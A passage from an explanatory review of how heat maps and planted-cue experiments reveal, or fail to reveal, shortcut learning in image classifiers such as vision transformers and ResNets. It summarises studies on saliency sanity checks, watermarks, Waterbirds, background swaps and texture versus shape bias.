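A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches and converts each into a list of numbers called a token. It adds one more, the class token, which gathers information for the final answer. In every layer, the model computes a matching score between each token and every token, including itself, and turns each token's scores into positive weights that add up to 1. For example, scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0 become weights of about 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08. The token then takes in a weighted average of what all the tokens contain. An attention map usually plots the class token's weights for the patches in the last layer.

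A weight of 0.61 means that most of the average comes from that patch's token. The weight doesn't show whether the patch's contents raise or lower the score for "waterbird", and the map is the same for every category. By the last layer, each token has also mixed with the others many times, so the token for a patch of sky may no longer contain much information about the sky.

### Maps that hardly depend on what the network has learned

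Heat maps can mislead because some methods respond to edges in the picture regardless of what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) took an Inception v3 network trained on ImageNet and replaced its weights with random numbers, one block at a time, starting from the output. They recomputed the maps at each of 17 stages and compared them with the originals. They also tested smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a method that explains the network should produce a different map for it than for the trained one.

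Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed this check, but Guided Backpropagation gave almost the same map as the weights were randomised. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, did too. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. Randomising the weights scrambled the signs of its values, so the correlation between old and new maps soon fell to about zero. But the outline of the bird was still visible after several blocks had been randomised, and a person looking at the map sees mainly the outline. Whether Grad-CAM passed also depended on the measure. By one index of visual similarity, its maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of Guided Backpropagation.

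In a second check, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95% of those labels. These networks could only guess on new pictures. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the network's answer, and the digit was recognisable in the map from Integrated Gradients.

Adebayo and colleagues explain why edges appear in these maps with a very small network that applies one 3 by 3 filter everywhere, replaces negative results with zero and adds up the rest. Each pixel affects nine results, and its gradient depends only on which of them are above zero. In a uniform area the pattern is the same around every pixel, so the gradient is constant. At an edge the pattern changes, so the edge appears in the map even if the filter is random. Methods that multiply the gradient by the input have a further bias. A black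 pixel has the value zero, so the product is zero whatever the gradient, and if a digit is on a black background, only the digit can be highlighted. An edge detector, which uses no network, produces pictures that look much like some of these maps.

Layer-wise relevance propagation, which revealed the horse tag, is similar to these methods. In networks with a common design, one version of it equals the gradient multiplied by the input. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) reports that maps from layer-wise relevance propagation still showed the structure of a bird after several blocks of the network were given random weights. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) is more favourable to methods that leave gradients unmodified as they pass back through the network, finding that all of them responded to random weights.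 The two results may be compatible, since a map's values can change a lot while its outline stays visible.

These checks are easy to pass because a random network differs so much from a trained one. A method could produce different maps for those two networks and still give the same map for a network that relies on a watermark and one that ignores it.

### Watermarks that stand out whatever their role

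Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, made that comparison directly. They prepared three versions of a collection of 4,800 cat photographs and 4,800 dog photographs. In the confounded version, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the balanced version, it appeared on half of each, so it carried no information about the animal. The third version had no watermarks. They trained convolutional networks on each version and tested every network on all three. The table gives the AUC, averaged over 25 runs.

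| Training pictures | Tested on confounded | Tested on balanced | Tested on unmarked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Unmarked | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks trained on confounded pictures had learned to use the watermark as a shortcut, as shown by a 0.13 drop in their AUC when it stopped predicting the animal. The networks trained on balanced pictures did equally well whether or not the watermark predicted the animal. Informative heat maps should therefore differ between the two groups of networks.

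Clark and colleagues tested five heat-map methods, including Integrated Gradients and two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation. For each map, they divided the average importance of the pixels under the watermark by the average over the whole picture. The ratio was about 1 when the test picture had no watermark and about 2 when it had one, regardless of how the network had been trained. Across all the networks, the presence of a watermark accounted for 45% to 67% of the variation in this ratio, depending on the method, while the type of training (confounded or balanced) accounted for only 2% or 3%. The ratio was highest for the networks that had never seen a watermark in training.

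An edge filter applied to the bare photographs gave a similar pattern, and so did the brightness of the pixels. To separate the effects of edges and brightness, Clark and colleagues reversed the number code so that 0 stood for white and 1 for black, which leaves the picture unchanged. The new networks were about as accurate as before. But two of the methods now gave the area under the watermark less importance than they did without a watermark, while two others still gave it more. The first two apparently respond mostly to large pixel values, and the other two to edges.

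In another experiment, Clark and colleagues made the lightness of the whole picture the cue, darkening half of 15,000 animal pictures and brightening half of 15,000 vehicle pictures. Networks trained on these pictures had an AUC of 0.97 on similar pictures and 0.64 when lightness no longer indicated the category. With four of the five methods, the importance of lightness depended mostly on how bright the test picture was, and again depended little on the network's training.

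The highlights on the watermark are partly accurate. The networks trained without watermarks did somewhat worse on marked pictures (0.87 and 0.85 instead of 0.90), so the watermark affected their output even though they had never learned it as a sign of anything. A network trained on balanced pictures may also have to process the watermark to discount it and recover the fur underneath. In both cases, a map can correctly highlight pixels that influence the output and still mislead someone who takes them for a shortcut. The study used only one type of network, with default settings, and did not test plain gradients or Grad-CAM.

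Clark and colleagues think that earlier successes with heat maps, including the horse tag, need re-examination. The evidence for the horse tag is stronger than most, because edited pictures confirmed it and the same method gave different heat maps for the neural network. Their objection applies more strongly to reports whose only evidence is a heat map highlighting a marker or ruler.

How a network represents features can also affect the map. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and colleagues (2026) argue in *SaliencyDecor* that when several features carry the same information, gradients spread across all of them and the map marks irrelevant areas. They trained networks to keep their features uncorrelated and obtained sharper maps that focused more on the object. But they judged the maps largely by eye and did not plant a known cue in the images to test them, so the sharper maps could look better without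 being more accurate.

### Background patches used for storage

In vision transformers, a bright spot in the background can have another cause. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, studied isolated peaks in attention maps, often over plain areas such as sky. They worked mainly with DINOv2, a family of transformers that learn from unlabelled pictures. In its largest model, about 2% of the patch tokens had a vector length roughly ten times that of the rest. These outliers emerged around layer 15 of 40, and only after a third of the training. They appeared only in the three largest of six model sizes, at patches that looked very similar to their neighbours.

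To find out what the outliers contained, Darcet and colleagues trained simple linear models on single tokens. The models correctly identified a patch's position from 41.7% of ordinary tokens but only 22.8% of outliers, and they also reconstructed the patch's pixels less accurately from outliers. But they classified the whole picture more accurately from a single outlier than from a single ordinary token. Accuracy was 85.2% from an outlier and 10.8% from an ordinary token on car photographs, 84.9% and 18.6% on bird photographs, and 69.0% and 65.8% on ImageNet.

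Darcet and colleagues infer that large transformers learn to recognise patches that carry little information and reuse their tokens to store information about the whole picture. When the class token then attends to a patch of sky, it collects this stored information, which may be mostly about the car. The map shows the attention weight correctly, but the patch's position no longer identifies where the evidence came from.

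Darcet and colleagues removed the outliers by giving the model a few extra tokens, called registers, that belong to no part of the picture. This worked in DINOv2 and in two other kinds of transformer, one trained on labels and one on captions. Accuracy on ImageNet stayed the same or rose slightly. With registers, a program that finds objects from DINOv2's features located 55.4% of them on PASCAL VOC 2007, up from 35.3%. For the caption-trained model, the figure fell from 38.8% to 37.1%. The researchers could not fully determine which aspects of training produce the outliers.

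Later papers also report the outliers but differ on the remedy. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces them to a small set of neurons and adds registers to models that are already trained, with results comparable to those of models trained with registers. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) points to a possible drawback. Registers let the class token take global information from tokens that don't correspond to any place in the picture, whereas without them it draws on the patches, which do. If 40% of its attention went to registers, a clean-looking map of the patches would account for only the other 60%.

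*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) compares several architectures and counts the largest 2% of tokens in each model as outliers. Darcet and colleagues had used a fixed cut-off, so a model without unusual tokens would have no outliers. Under the 2% rule every model has outliers by definition, so the useful question is whether those outliers behave differently from the other tokens.

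### When the map looks right and the model is wrong

A heat map of a test picture can mark only what is in that picture. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) trained a network to distinguish sheep from cows, after adding a red square to the bottom right corner of the training pictures of sheep. The test pictures had no square, and the network often classified the sheep in them as cows because it had learned to identify sheep by the square. A Grad-CAM heat map of one of these pictures marked mainly the sheep. Someone who saw it might conclude that the network had based its answer on the animal, and that the animal was hard to recognise.

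The cause of the mistake was in the training data, so Bacha and George looked for it there. Their method first finds the training pictures that most affected how the network treated a given test picture. For each picture, they compute the gradient of the network's error with respect to its weights, which gives the direction in which training on that picture would push the weights. They compare the directions for a training picture and the test picture using the cosine of the angle between them. If the directions are similar, a training step on the training picture also reduces the error on the test picture. The method then computes how this cosine would change with each pixel of the training picture and draws the result as a heat map.

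For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training pictures were sheep with the red square, and the heat map marked the square. This is a single illustrated case, and a bright red square is conspicuous enough that it could stand out for other reasons. But Bacha and George also varied the share of training pictures with the square. Their method gave the square more importance as the network came to depend on it more, which edge detection alone would not explain.

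They also tested the method on ordinary pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They kept only the 10% of a training picture's pixels that the map ranked highest, filled in the rest with an average colour, and gave the network one more training step on the result. The error on the test picture, measured by the training loss, fell by 0.156 on average, compared with 0.083 when they kept a random 10% of the pixels. The advantage over random pixels was clear when they kept up to 60% of the pixels, but at 70% it was no longer distinguishable from chance.

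A map can also mark the correct part of a picture while the network uses the wrong property of it. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) studied networks that detect glaucoma, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina. To check for glaucoma, doctors compare the width of the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, with the width of the cup, a hollow inside the disc. The size of the disc alone is not a sign of glaucoma. The researchers used SHAP, which covers different regions of a picture and estimates each region's contribution from how the output changes. The SHAP map marked the disc, along with parts of the picture's border. The AUC scores also looked reassuring, at 0.78 for networks trained and tested on the disc alone and 0.58 for those that saw everything except the disc.

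Sourget and colleagues then enlarged the visible area around the disc, but only in the pictures of one class. The AUC of the disc-only networks rose to 1.0 at the smallest enlargement and stayed there. The networks were evidently very sensitive to the size of the visible area, which normally matches the size of the disc. Because disc size varies between populations, such a network could do worse on patients from groups that are rare in the training data. The test is less direct evidence about networks that see the whole retina, because it used networks trained on masked pictures and the enlargement also exposed some tissue around the disc. Still, a doctor could not tell from a map that marks only locations whether a network had compared the disc with the cup or just measured the disc.

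### Finding a cue that nobody suspects

Heat maps would be most useful if they revealed cues that nobody had thought of. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether they do, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a cue, which was a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a slight blur of the background, to one class of training pictures. To check that a network relied on the cue, they added it to new pictures that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as flawed if more than 85% of these pictures switched to the cue's class. In the sound network they used for comparison, fewer than 10% switched for every cue and class.

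The ideal map for a flawed network marks only the tag. The table shows how closely the actual maps of tagged pictures resembled that ideal. Identical images score 1, and unrelated ones score close to 0. A sound network's maps should score low.

| Method | Hand X-rays, flawed | Hand X-rays, sound | Dogs, flawed | Dogs, sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
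| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

All four methods marked the tag when the network relied on it, but they also marked it when the network ignored it, often almost as strongly. On the dog pictures, the plain gradient came closer to the ideal map for the sound network than for the flawed one. Plain gradients passed the randomisation checks in 2018, so a method can pass those checks and still mark a feature the network ignores. None of the methods reliably revealed the background blur.

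The researchers also considered a tester who has only pictures without the tag. On untagged hand X-rays, the maps from the flawed and sound networks were only weakly similar for three of the four methods, with similarity scores from 0.35 to 0.39. But a map of an untagged picture can't highlight a tag, and any two networks may produce somewhat different maps.

In the second part of the study, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Some were warned about possible spurious cues. Among those who were not warned, people who saw no explanation gave the flawed classifier a median rating of 4, while those who saw SmoothGrad maps or either of two other kinds of explanation gave it a median of 3. The explanations made people more hesitant, but none led them to reject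 the classifier.

With the warning, TCAV was the only kind of explanation that brought the median down to 2. It estimates how much a network's output depends on a concept that the user defines with example pictures, so a tester can use it to check for stripes only after thinking of them. SmoothGrad maps left the median at 3 even with the warning. The students in the husky experiment had found the snow far more easily, perhaps because it filled much of the picture and they had seen the classifier make two revealing mistakes.

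*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is less pessimistic about cues that the tester doesn't know. It compares explanations for networks with and without a spurious cue, and argues that some methods may be effective. A measurable difference between the explanations would help someone who had both kinds of network, but a tester with a single network of unknown quality has nothing to compare it with and still has to notice the cue.

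### Changing the picture and measuring the output

A tester can determine whether a model relies on a region by removing it, inserting it into another picture, or swapping it for something else, and measuring how the output changes. Adebayo and colleagues used this method, without any heat maps, to classify their networks as flawed or sound. It would also have revealed the sheep classifier's flaw. If adding a red square to a picture of a cow changes the answer to "sheep", the network relies on the square, even though Grad-CAM marked only the animal.

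The effect of removing a region is hard to interpret because something else takes its place. Sourget and colleagues blacked out the lungs in 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection. The outline of the black area still revealed the shape of the lungs, so they also made a version with a black rectangle over the whole region. Networks trained and tested on X-rays with the rectangle had an AUC of at least 0.85 for fluid around the lungs and 0.74 for pneumonia. A model given only the patient's age, sex and the direction of the X-ray scored 0.72 and 0.60. A radiology resident found only 2 of the 35 conditions present in pictures without lungs, so the networks probably relied mostly on something other than visible signs of disease. On X-rays from a different collection, the networks trained on images without lungs scored only 0.51 to 0.63, as one would expect if they relied on cues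 specific to PadChest.

These results prove that the rest of the picture contains usable information, but a network trained on complete X-rays might not use it. Sourget and colleagues therefore also trained networks on complete X-rays and then covered part of the test pictures. For all five conditions, these networks did better with the lungs covered than with only the lungs visible. Part of the reason may be that an X-ray cut out along the edge of the lungs looks unlike anything in the training data. The cut also distorts the features computed near the edge and can remove real evidence, such as the heart or fluid just outside the lungs. Accuracy returned almost to normal as the researchers enlarged the visible area around the lungs, which fits either explanation.

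A control helps separate the effect of losing a region from the effect of the edit itself. Suppose the probability of "waterbird" falls from 0.90 to 0.40 when a tester paints over the water, and to 0.75 when they paint over an equally large area of plain sky. Roughly 0.15 of the drop may then come from the paint, which leaves about 0.35 for the water. DeGrave and colleagues used a control of this kind when they swapped random patches between X-rays. Replacing the water with a realistic lawn would produce fewer artefacts than a grey rectangle, but the lawn is a cue for "landbird", so the change in output would combine the loss of one cue with the gain of another. A tester can also check for the same reliance by inserting the water behind a landbird. If both swaps move the output towards the category that the new background suggests, an artefact is less likely to explain both results.

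A model may rely on a region even if removing that region leaves its output unchanged. If a duck picture contains both water and reeds, and either is enough for the answer "waterbird", removing only one of them has no effect. The tester would see the reliance only after removing both.

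## Experiments that plant a misleading cue

Editing a photograph can show whether a trained model relies on a cue, but not how strong the correlation in the training data had to be for the model to learn it. To study that, experimenters plant a cue themselves. They choose how often it appears with each label in the training pictures, train a network, and test it on pictures where the cue no longer predicts the label. A network that ignored the cue would do equally well whether or not the cue predicted the label. Clark and colleagues used this design when they added watermarks to pictures of cats and dogs.

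Coloured MNIST, a dataset from 2019, consists of handwritten digits in red or green, and the task is to tell 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so someone who read every digit perfectly would agree with the label only 75% of the time. Colour agrees with the label in 80% or 90% of the training pictures, depending on the subset, but in only 10% of the test pictures. A network that relies only on colour is therefore more accurate than a perfect reader in training, but is right on only 10% of the test pictures. Because colour was the better predictor in training, this result doesn't show whether a network would also choose a cue that predicts the label less well than the object does.

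In a bachelor's thesis, *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Hidayat (2026) kept the cue perfectly predictive during training and varied how hard it was to learn. Each picture showed a black digit on a small colour photograph. Each of the ten digits had its own set of 1 to 64 background photographs, so a network could find the label by memorising backgrounds. The test pictures paired the same backgrounds with different digits. When each digit had very few backgrounds, a small convolutional network nearly always gave the digit that had appeared on that background in training. With 8 backgrounds per digit, it classified 71.3% of the test pictures correctly, and with 32 or more it exceeded 91%. This network apparently found it harder to memorise 320 backgrounds than to learn to recognise the digits.

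Two larger networks scored only 13.0% and 26.6% with 8 backgrounds per digit, perhaps because they could memorise more. The small network's score of 71.3% fell by 33 percentage points when Hidayat trained it with cross-entropy, the usual error measure for classifiers, instead of squared error.

How an experimenter breaks the link also affects the result. With 4 backgrounds per digit, the small network scored 37.5% when familiar backgrounds accompanied the wrong digits and 45.7% when the backgrounds were new. New backgrounds can cause errors because they are unfamiliar, but they don't steer the network toward a particular wrong answer.

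### Waterbirds

Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds, their collection of composite bird pictures, from CUB, a set of photographs that comes with each bird's species and outline. They labelled seabirds (such as albatrosses, gulls and puffins) and waterfowl (such as mallards and grebes) as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. They then cut out each bird and pasted it onto a photograph of an ocean or lake, or of a bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds and 95% of landbirds have the matching background.

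The training set contains 4,795 pictures, 56 of which show waterbirds on land. The other group sizes in the table are estimated from these two numbers and the 95% rule.

| Group | Training pictures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | about 3,500 | 73% |
| Waterbirds on water | about 1,060 | 22% |
| Landbirds on water | about 180 | 4% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1% |

Another 1,199 pictures are for choosing settings and 5,794 are for testing, according to *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023). In both sets, half the birds of each kind are on land and half are on water, so a tester can measure accuracy on the mismatched groups more precisely. To calculate overall average accuracy, Sagawa and colleagues weighted each group by its share of the training set.

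They used ResNet-50, a common convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, and trained it further to minimise the average error. The table compares three versions of this ordinary training.

| Training | Average on test pictures | Worst group, training pictures | Worst group, test pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 passes through the data | 97.3% | 100% | 60.0% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 95.7% | 35.7% | 21.3% |
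| One pass through the data | 93.8% | 7.1% | 6.7% |

After one training pass, the network misclassified almost every picture in its worst group, even those it had trained on. This would be expected if it judged mainly by the background. After 300 passes, it classified every training picture correctly but still misclassified four in ten new pictures from the worst group. It had probably memorised many of the exceptions without learning a rule that covered new ones.

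*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (2023) also reports perfect training accuracy after ordinary training, and reports that test accuracy was worst for waterbirds on land. This group counts for just over 1% of the average. If it was also the worst group for Sagawa and colleagues, the other three groups must have averaged about 97.7%, so the best group scored at least that.

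The background may not explain the whole difference between groups. Landbirds outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one in the training set, so "landbird" is the safer guess when a picture is unclear. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), a study of which features networks learn most readily, reports that this imbalance itself became a shortcut. Comparing waterbirds on land with waterbirds on water gives a better estimate of the background's effect than comparing the best group with the worst, because the two waterbird groups share the less common label.

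### Swapping the backgrounds of ordinary photographs

The correlation in Waterbirds is artificial. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) instead studied the correlations already in ImageNet, and broke them by editing the pictures. They sorted some of ImageNet's categories into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, vehicle, insect and fish, so random guessing would score 11%. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-9, has 5,045 training and 450 test photographs per class.

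Xiao and colleagues trained networks on backgrounds alone, and these networks scored around 40% to 50% on both new backgrounds and complete photographs. The researchers hid the objects by blacking them out or covering them with copies of the background. Copied background is the better test because a black area can reveal an object's size or outline.

They also cut out objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs. Because pasting can itself confuse a network, they compared objects on a new background from their own class with objects on a background from a random class. The table shows the results for two copies of ResNet-50, one trained on all of ImageNet and the other only on its pictures of the nine classes.

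| Test pictures | Trained on all of ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Complete photographs | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Background only | 17.8% | 43.6% |
| Object on a background from its own class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |

Replacing a background from the right class with a random one lowered the two networks' accuracy by 6.0 and 14.3 percentage points. Across all ten networks, the drop ranged from 6.0 to 22.0 points. Xiao and colleagues could not explain why training on all of ImageNet made the drop smaller. In a preliminary check, they found no evidence that the larger number of pictures or the finer categories were responsible.

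Of the five networks trained on the nine classes, the most accurate learned more from backgrounds than the least accurate but depended on them less, which is roughly how a good classifier should treat context. It scored 45.7% on backgrounds alone, while the least accurate scored 41.5%. With random backgrounds, its accuracy fell by 13.0 points, compared with 22.0 for the least accurate.

The researchers in this study could find a background that made a network answer with the background's class for 87.5% of the objects, but they had searched for the most misleading one. They also estimate that networks need the background to classify about 35% of the pictures, counting every picture that a network classified correctly when complete and incorrectly when the object was on a random background. This estimate is probably too high, because the pasting itself will have caused some of those errors.

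A randomly chosen background can also be a cue for another class. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) therefore includes control pictures of cut-out objects on plain black, plain white or random-noise backgrounds.

Xiao and colleagues also trained a network on objects with random backgrounds. Its accuracy on backgrounds alone was only 15%. Compared with a network trained on ordinary photographs, it was 17.3 percentage points more accurate on objects with random backgrounds, but less accurate on ordinary photographs, where the background would have helped.

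### Which cue a network chooses

In Waterbirds, the bird always determines the label and the background matches that label only 95% of the time, but ordinary training still produces networks that rely on the background. Something other than predictive value must therefore affect which cue a network learns to use. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) investigated this in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* by making several cues equally predictive.

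The researchers used simple pictures of coloured shapes in three classes. For example, the first class might contain only small red squares, the second medium-sized green ellipses, and the third large blue triangles. A network can classify all of these correctly by colour, shape or size alone. The researchers then tested the network on the other combinations of these features. If it puts a large red triangle in the first class, it is using colour.

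Each network received a separate score for every cue, equal to the accuracy it would have if that cue alone determined the right answer. Three colours and three shapes make nine combinations, and in three of them colour and shape indicate the same class. A network that uses only colour would therefore score 100% for colour and 33.3% for shape.

Scimeca and colleagues trained a simple feed-forward network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer ten times each, with different random starting weights. All three scored close to 100% for colour. The feed-forward network and the transformer did not use the other cues, while the convolutional network also made some use of size, shape and orientation. When the researchers left colour out of the competing cues, the networks used size instead. On photographs of faces in which ethnicity, gender and age predicted the label equally well, all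 three relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. The researchers attribute this pattern of cue use to the simplicity of the cues.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguished a feature's predictivity, which is how often it indicates the correct label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. They generated artificial data with a core feature and a shortcut feature, each a single number whose sign matched the label with a chosen probability. They spread both numbers over a list of 100 values and made the shortcut more available by multiplying it by a larger factor.

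Even an ideal classifier would make some use of the shortcut if it added information. Hermann and colleagues therefore calculated the best possible classifier for the same data and measured how far a network departed from it:

shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the best classifier

Reliance ranges from −1 to 1. It is high when a classifier's answers follow the sign of the shortcut feature more closely than the sign of the core feature.

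When both features predicted the label correctly 90% of the time, networks relied too much on the more available one. When the shortcut was 64 times as strong as the core feature, networks relied too much on the shortcut even though it was correct only 85% of the time. The bias was larger in deeper networks.

The researchers repeated the experiment with pictures of a circle and a square, using the colour of each shape as one of the two features. The circle was the shortcut, and they made it more available by enlarging it. When the circle covered four times as many pixels as the square, a ResNet-18 (a smaller relative of ResNet-50) relied too much on the circle, even when the circle was the less reliable sign of the label. This may be one reason backgrounds are common shortcuts, since they often fill most of a photograph.

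Hermann and colleagues then made versions of Waterbirds in which the bird indicated the label 99% of the time, and varied how often the background did. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds fell much further than it would for an ideal classifier. Enlarging the bird, deleting patches of the background or removing the background's colour raised accuracy on these images. Because these changes did not alter the correlation, the improvement is good evidence that availability has an effect of its own.

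In a trained network, a cue's availability may be harder to separate from its correlation with the label. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* measures availability from the network itself and reports higher availability for cues that correlated more strongly with the label.

The type of network can also matter. In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2025) planted cues whose position or brightness revealed the class, then tested networks on pictures with and without the cues. Vision transformers almost entirely ignored the real content of the pictures when a cue was present, especially if they had no information about each patch's position. Convolutional networks were less likely to rely on the cue alone when their weights changed in small steps during training. Scimeca and colleagues had found a similar difference, but two comparisons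 on artificial cues are weak evidence about transformers in general.

### Texture or shape

A cat's fur is part of the cat, so it is not spurious in the way a pond behind a duck is. But a network that recognises cats only by their fur will fail on a hairless cat or a drawing. Researchers disagree about how much convolutional networks depend on texture.

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether convolutional neural networks (CNNs) classify pictures by shape or by texture. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 pictures whose shape suggested one category and whose texture suggested another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People saw each picture for 0.3 seconds and chose one of 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture,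 95.9% matched the shape. The share was much lower for four networks trained on ImageNet: 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

The networks were also worse than people at recognising black silhouettes and line drawings. Geirhos and colleagues did not want to rely on this result, because such pictures look very different from the photographs in ImageNet, and that difference alone could cause the errors.

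They also found that the preference depends on the training pictures. After they trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, its share of shape answers rose to 81%.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, criticise the experiment with mixed pictures. Style transfer copied colours and pieces of outline along with the texture. It also repainted the background, so signs of the texture category filled the whole picture, while signs of the shape category appeared only in the object. People answered by clicking on icons of object outlines, which may have encouraged them to choose shape.

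Burgert and colleagues instead suppressed one kind of information at a time in 800 ordinary photographs. They disrupted the overall shape by cutting each photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the pieces. A 6 by 6 grid also broke up local shapes, such as an ear or a wheel. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale. They tested 20 people and 12 networks. The table shows how much of their original accuracy the people and four of the networks kept.

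| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| Vision transformer from CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Disrupting local shape reduced the accuracy of the ResNet-50 with basic training far more than removing texture did. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape. Modern training, with more varied pictures and a longer schedule, more than doubled the accuracy that ResNet-50 kept and brought it close to the ordinary vision transformer. Comparing network types can therefore be misleading if their training also differs. In further tests, networks for medical images depended more on colour, and networks for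 aerial and satellite pictures depended more on texture.

The comparison between shape and texture is not quite fair, because the edits differed in strength. By the researchers' own measurements, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture signal, while shuffling a 6 by 6 grid left less than a fifth of the shape signal. Shuffling also adds artificial edges between the pieces. The larger loss after shuffling may therefore come partly from the harsher edit. Burgert and colleagues also suppressed two kinds of information at once, and found that networks did best with only shape left, worse with only texture, and very badly with only colour. This supports their conclusion, although the edits were still unequal.

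The results of the two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Geirhos and colleagues measured which cue a network follows when shape and texture disagree. Burgert and colleagues measured how well a network recognises pictures when one cue is weakened and the others still indicate the right answer. A network could follow texture in a mixed picture and still recognise a smoothed photograph by its shape. The studies also distinguish texture from shape differently. Geirhos and colleagues count a picture filled with rows of bottles as a bottle texture, even though each bottle has a shape. A network that recognised the small bottles would be using texture by their definition and local shape by Burgert and colleagues' definition. Both sets of results are consistent with a network that relies heavily on small-scale detail, but how much of that detail is surface pattern remains in dispute.

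A New York University study by Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues, published in *iScience* in September 2026, focused on overall shape. The researchers compared people with more than 200 networks on 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories, according to the German news-agency report *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (dpa-AFX). The pictures included black silhouettes, patches of texture without an outline, and arrangements of many small objects that kept the details but destroyed the usual outline. No network matched the human pattern across all conditions, and the networks did worse than people whenever only the silhouette could identify the object.

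In a follow-up experiment, the researchers filled the outlines of animals and objects with small crosses. People could still name them, but most networks failed, classifying cats and butterflies as crossword puzzles, window grilles or chain mail. So many of the wrong answers were things with a grid or mesh pattern that the networks were evidently responding to the crosses. Confusion over unfamiliar pictures, which Geirhos and colleagues had warned about, would not alone explain those answers. The experiment doesn't settle the dispute between Geirhos and Burgert, because a cross is a small shape but a field of crosses is a texture.

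The study seems to contradict one of Burgert's results. In Burgert's tests, the CLIP transformer kept almost exactly as much accuracy as people did. In the New York study, networks trained on pictures and text together were also more like people overall, but they lost this advantage when the overall shape was disrupted or was the only information left. Shuffling pieces of a photograph disrupts the overall shape, while a silhouette leaves nothing else, so CLIP could match people in the shuffling test and still fall behind on silhouettes.

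### Limits of planted cues

Planted cues are usually much simpler than the ones that occur by accident. A colour or a coloured patch is easy to add and describe, while the differences between two hospitals' X-rays may combine contrast, sharpness and the patient's position. Experimenters also choose how strong the correlation is. In Hidayat's pictures the background always revealed the label, which is rare outside an experiment. The birds in Waterbirds have no reflections in the water and no reeds in front of them, so they may be easier or harder for a network to separate from the background than birds in ordinary photographs.

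Most of these datasets also have only one intended cue. *Take One Gram of Neural Features, Get Enhanced Group Robustness* (2022) uses COCO-on-Places, in which several kinds of background correlate with the objects pasted onto them. UrbanCars, a later dataset, plants two different cues in each picture. Having several cues can interfere with the measurements. For example, *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* reports that its measure of availability cannot detect a shortcut that a network learns after another.

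Experimenters can measure how much a model relies on a planted cue because they know where it is and can change it. But even a controlled experiment can contain cues they don't know about. In the face pictures that Scimeca and colleagues used, ethnicity, gender and age all predicted the label, and the networks classified new pictures of the same kind perfectly. The networks' scores for the three cues were too low to explain this, so the networks had probably also used something in the photographs that the researchers had not labelled.

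## Why training favours an irrelevant cue

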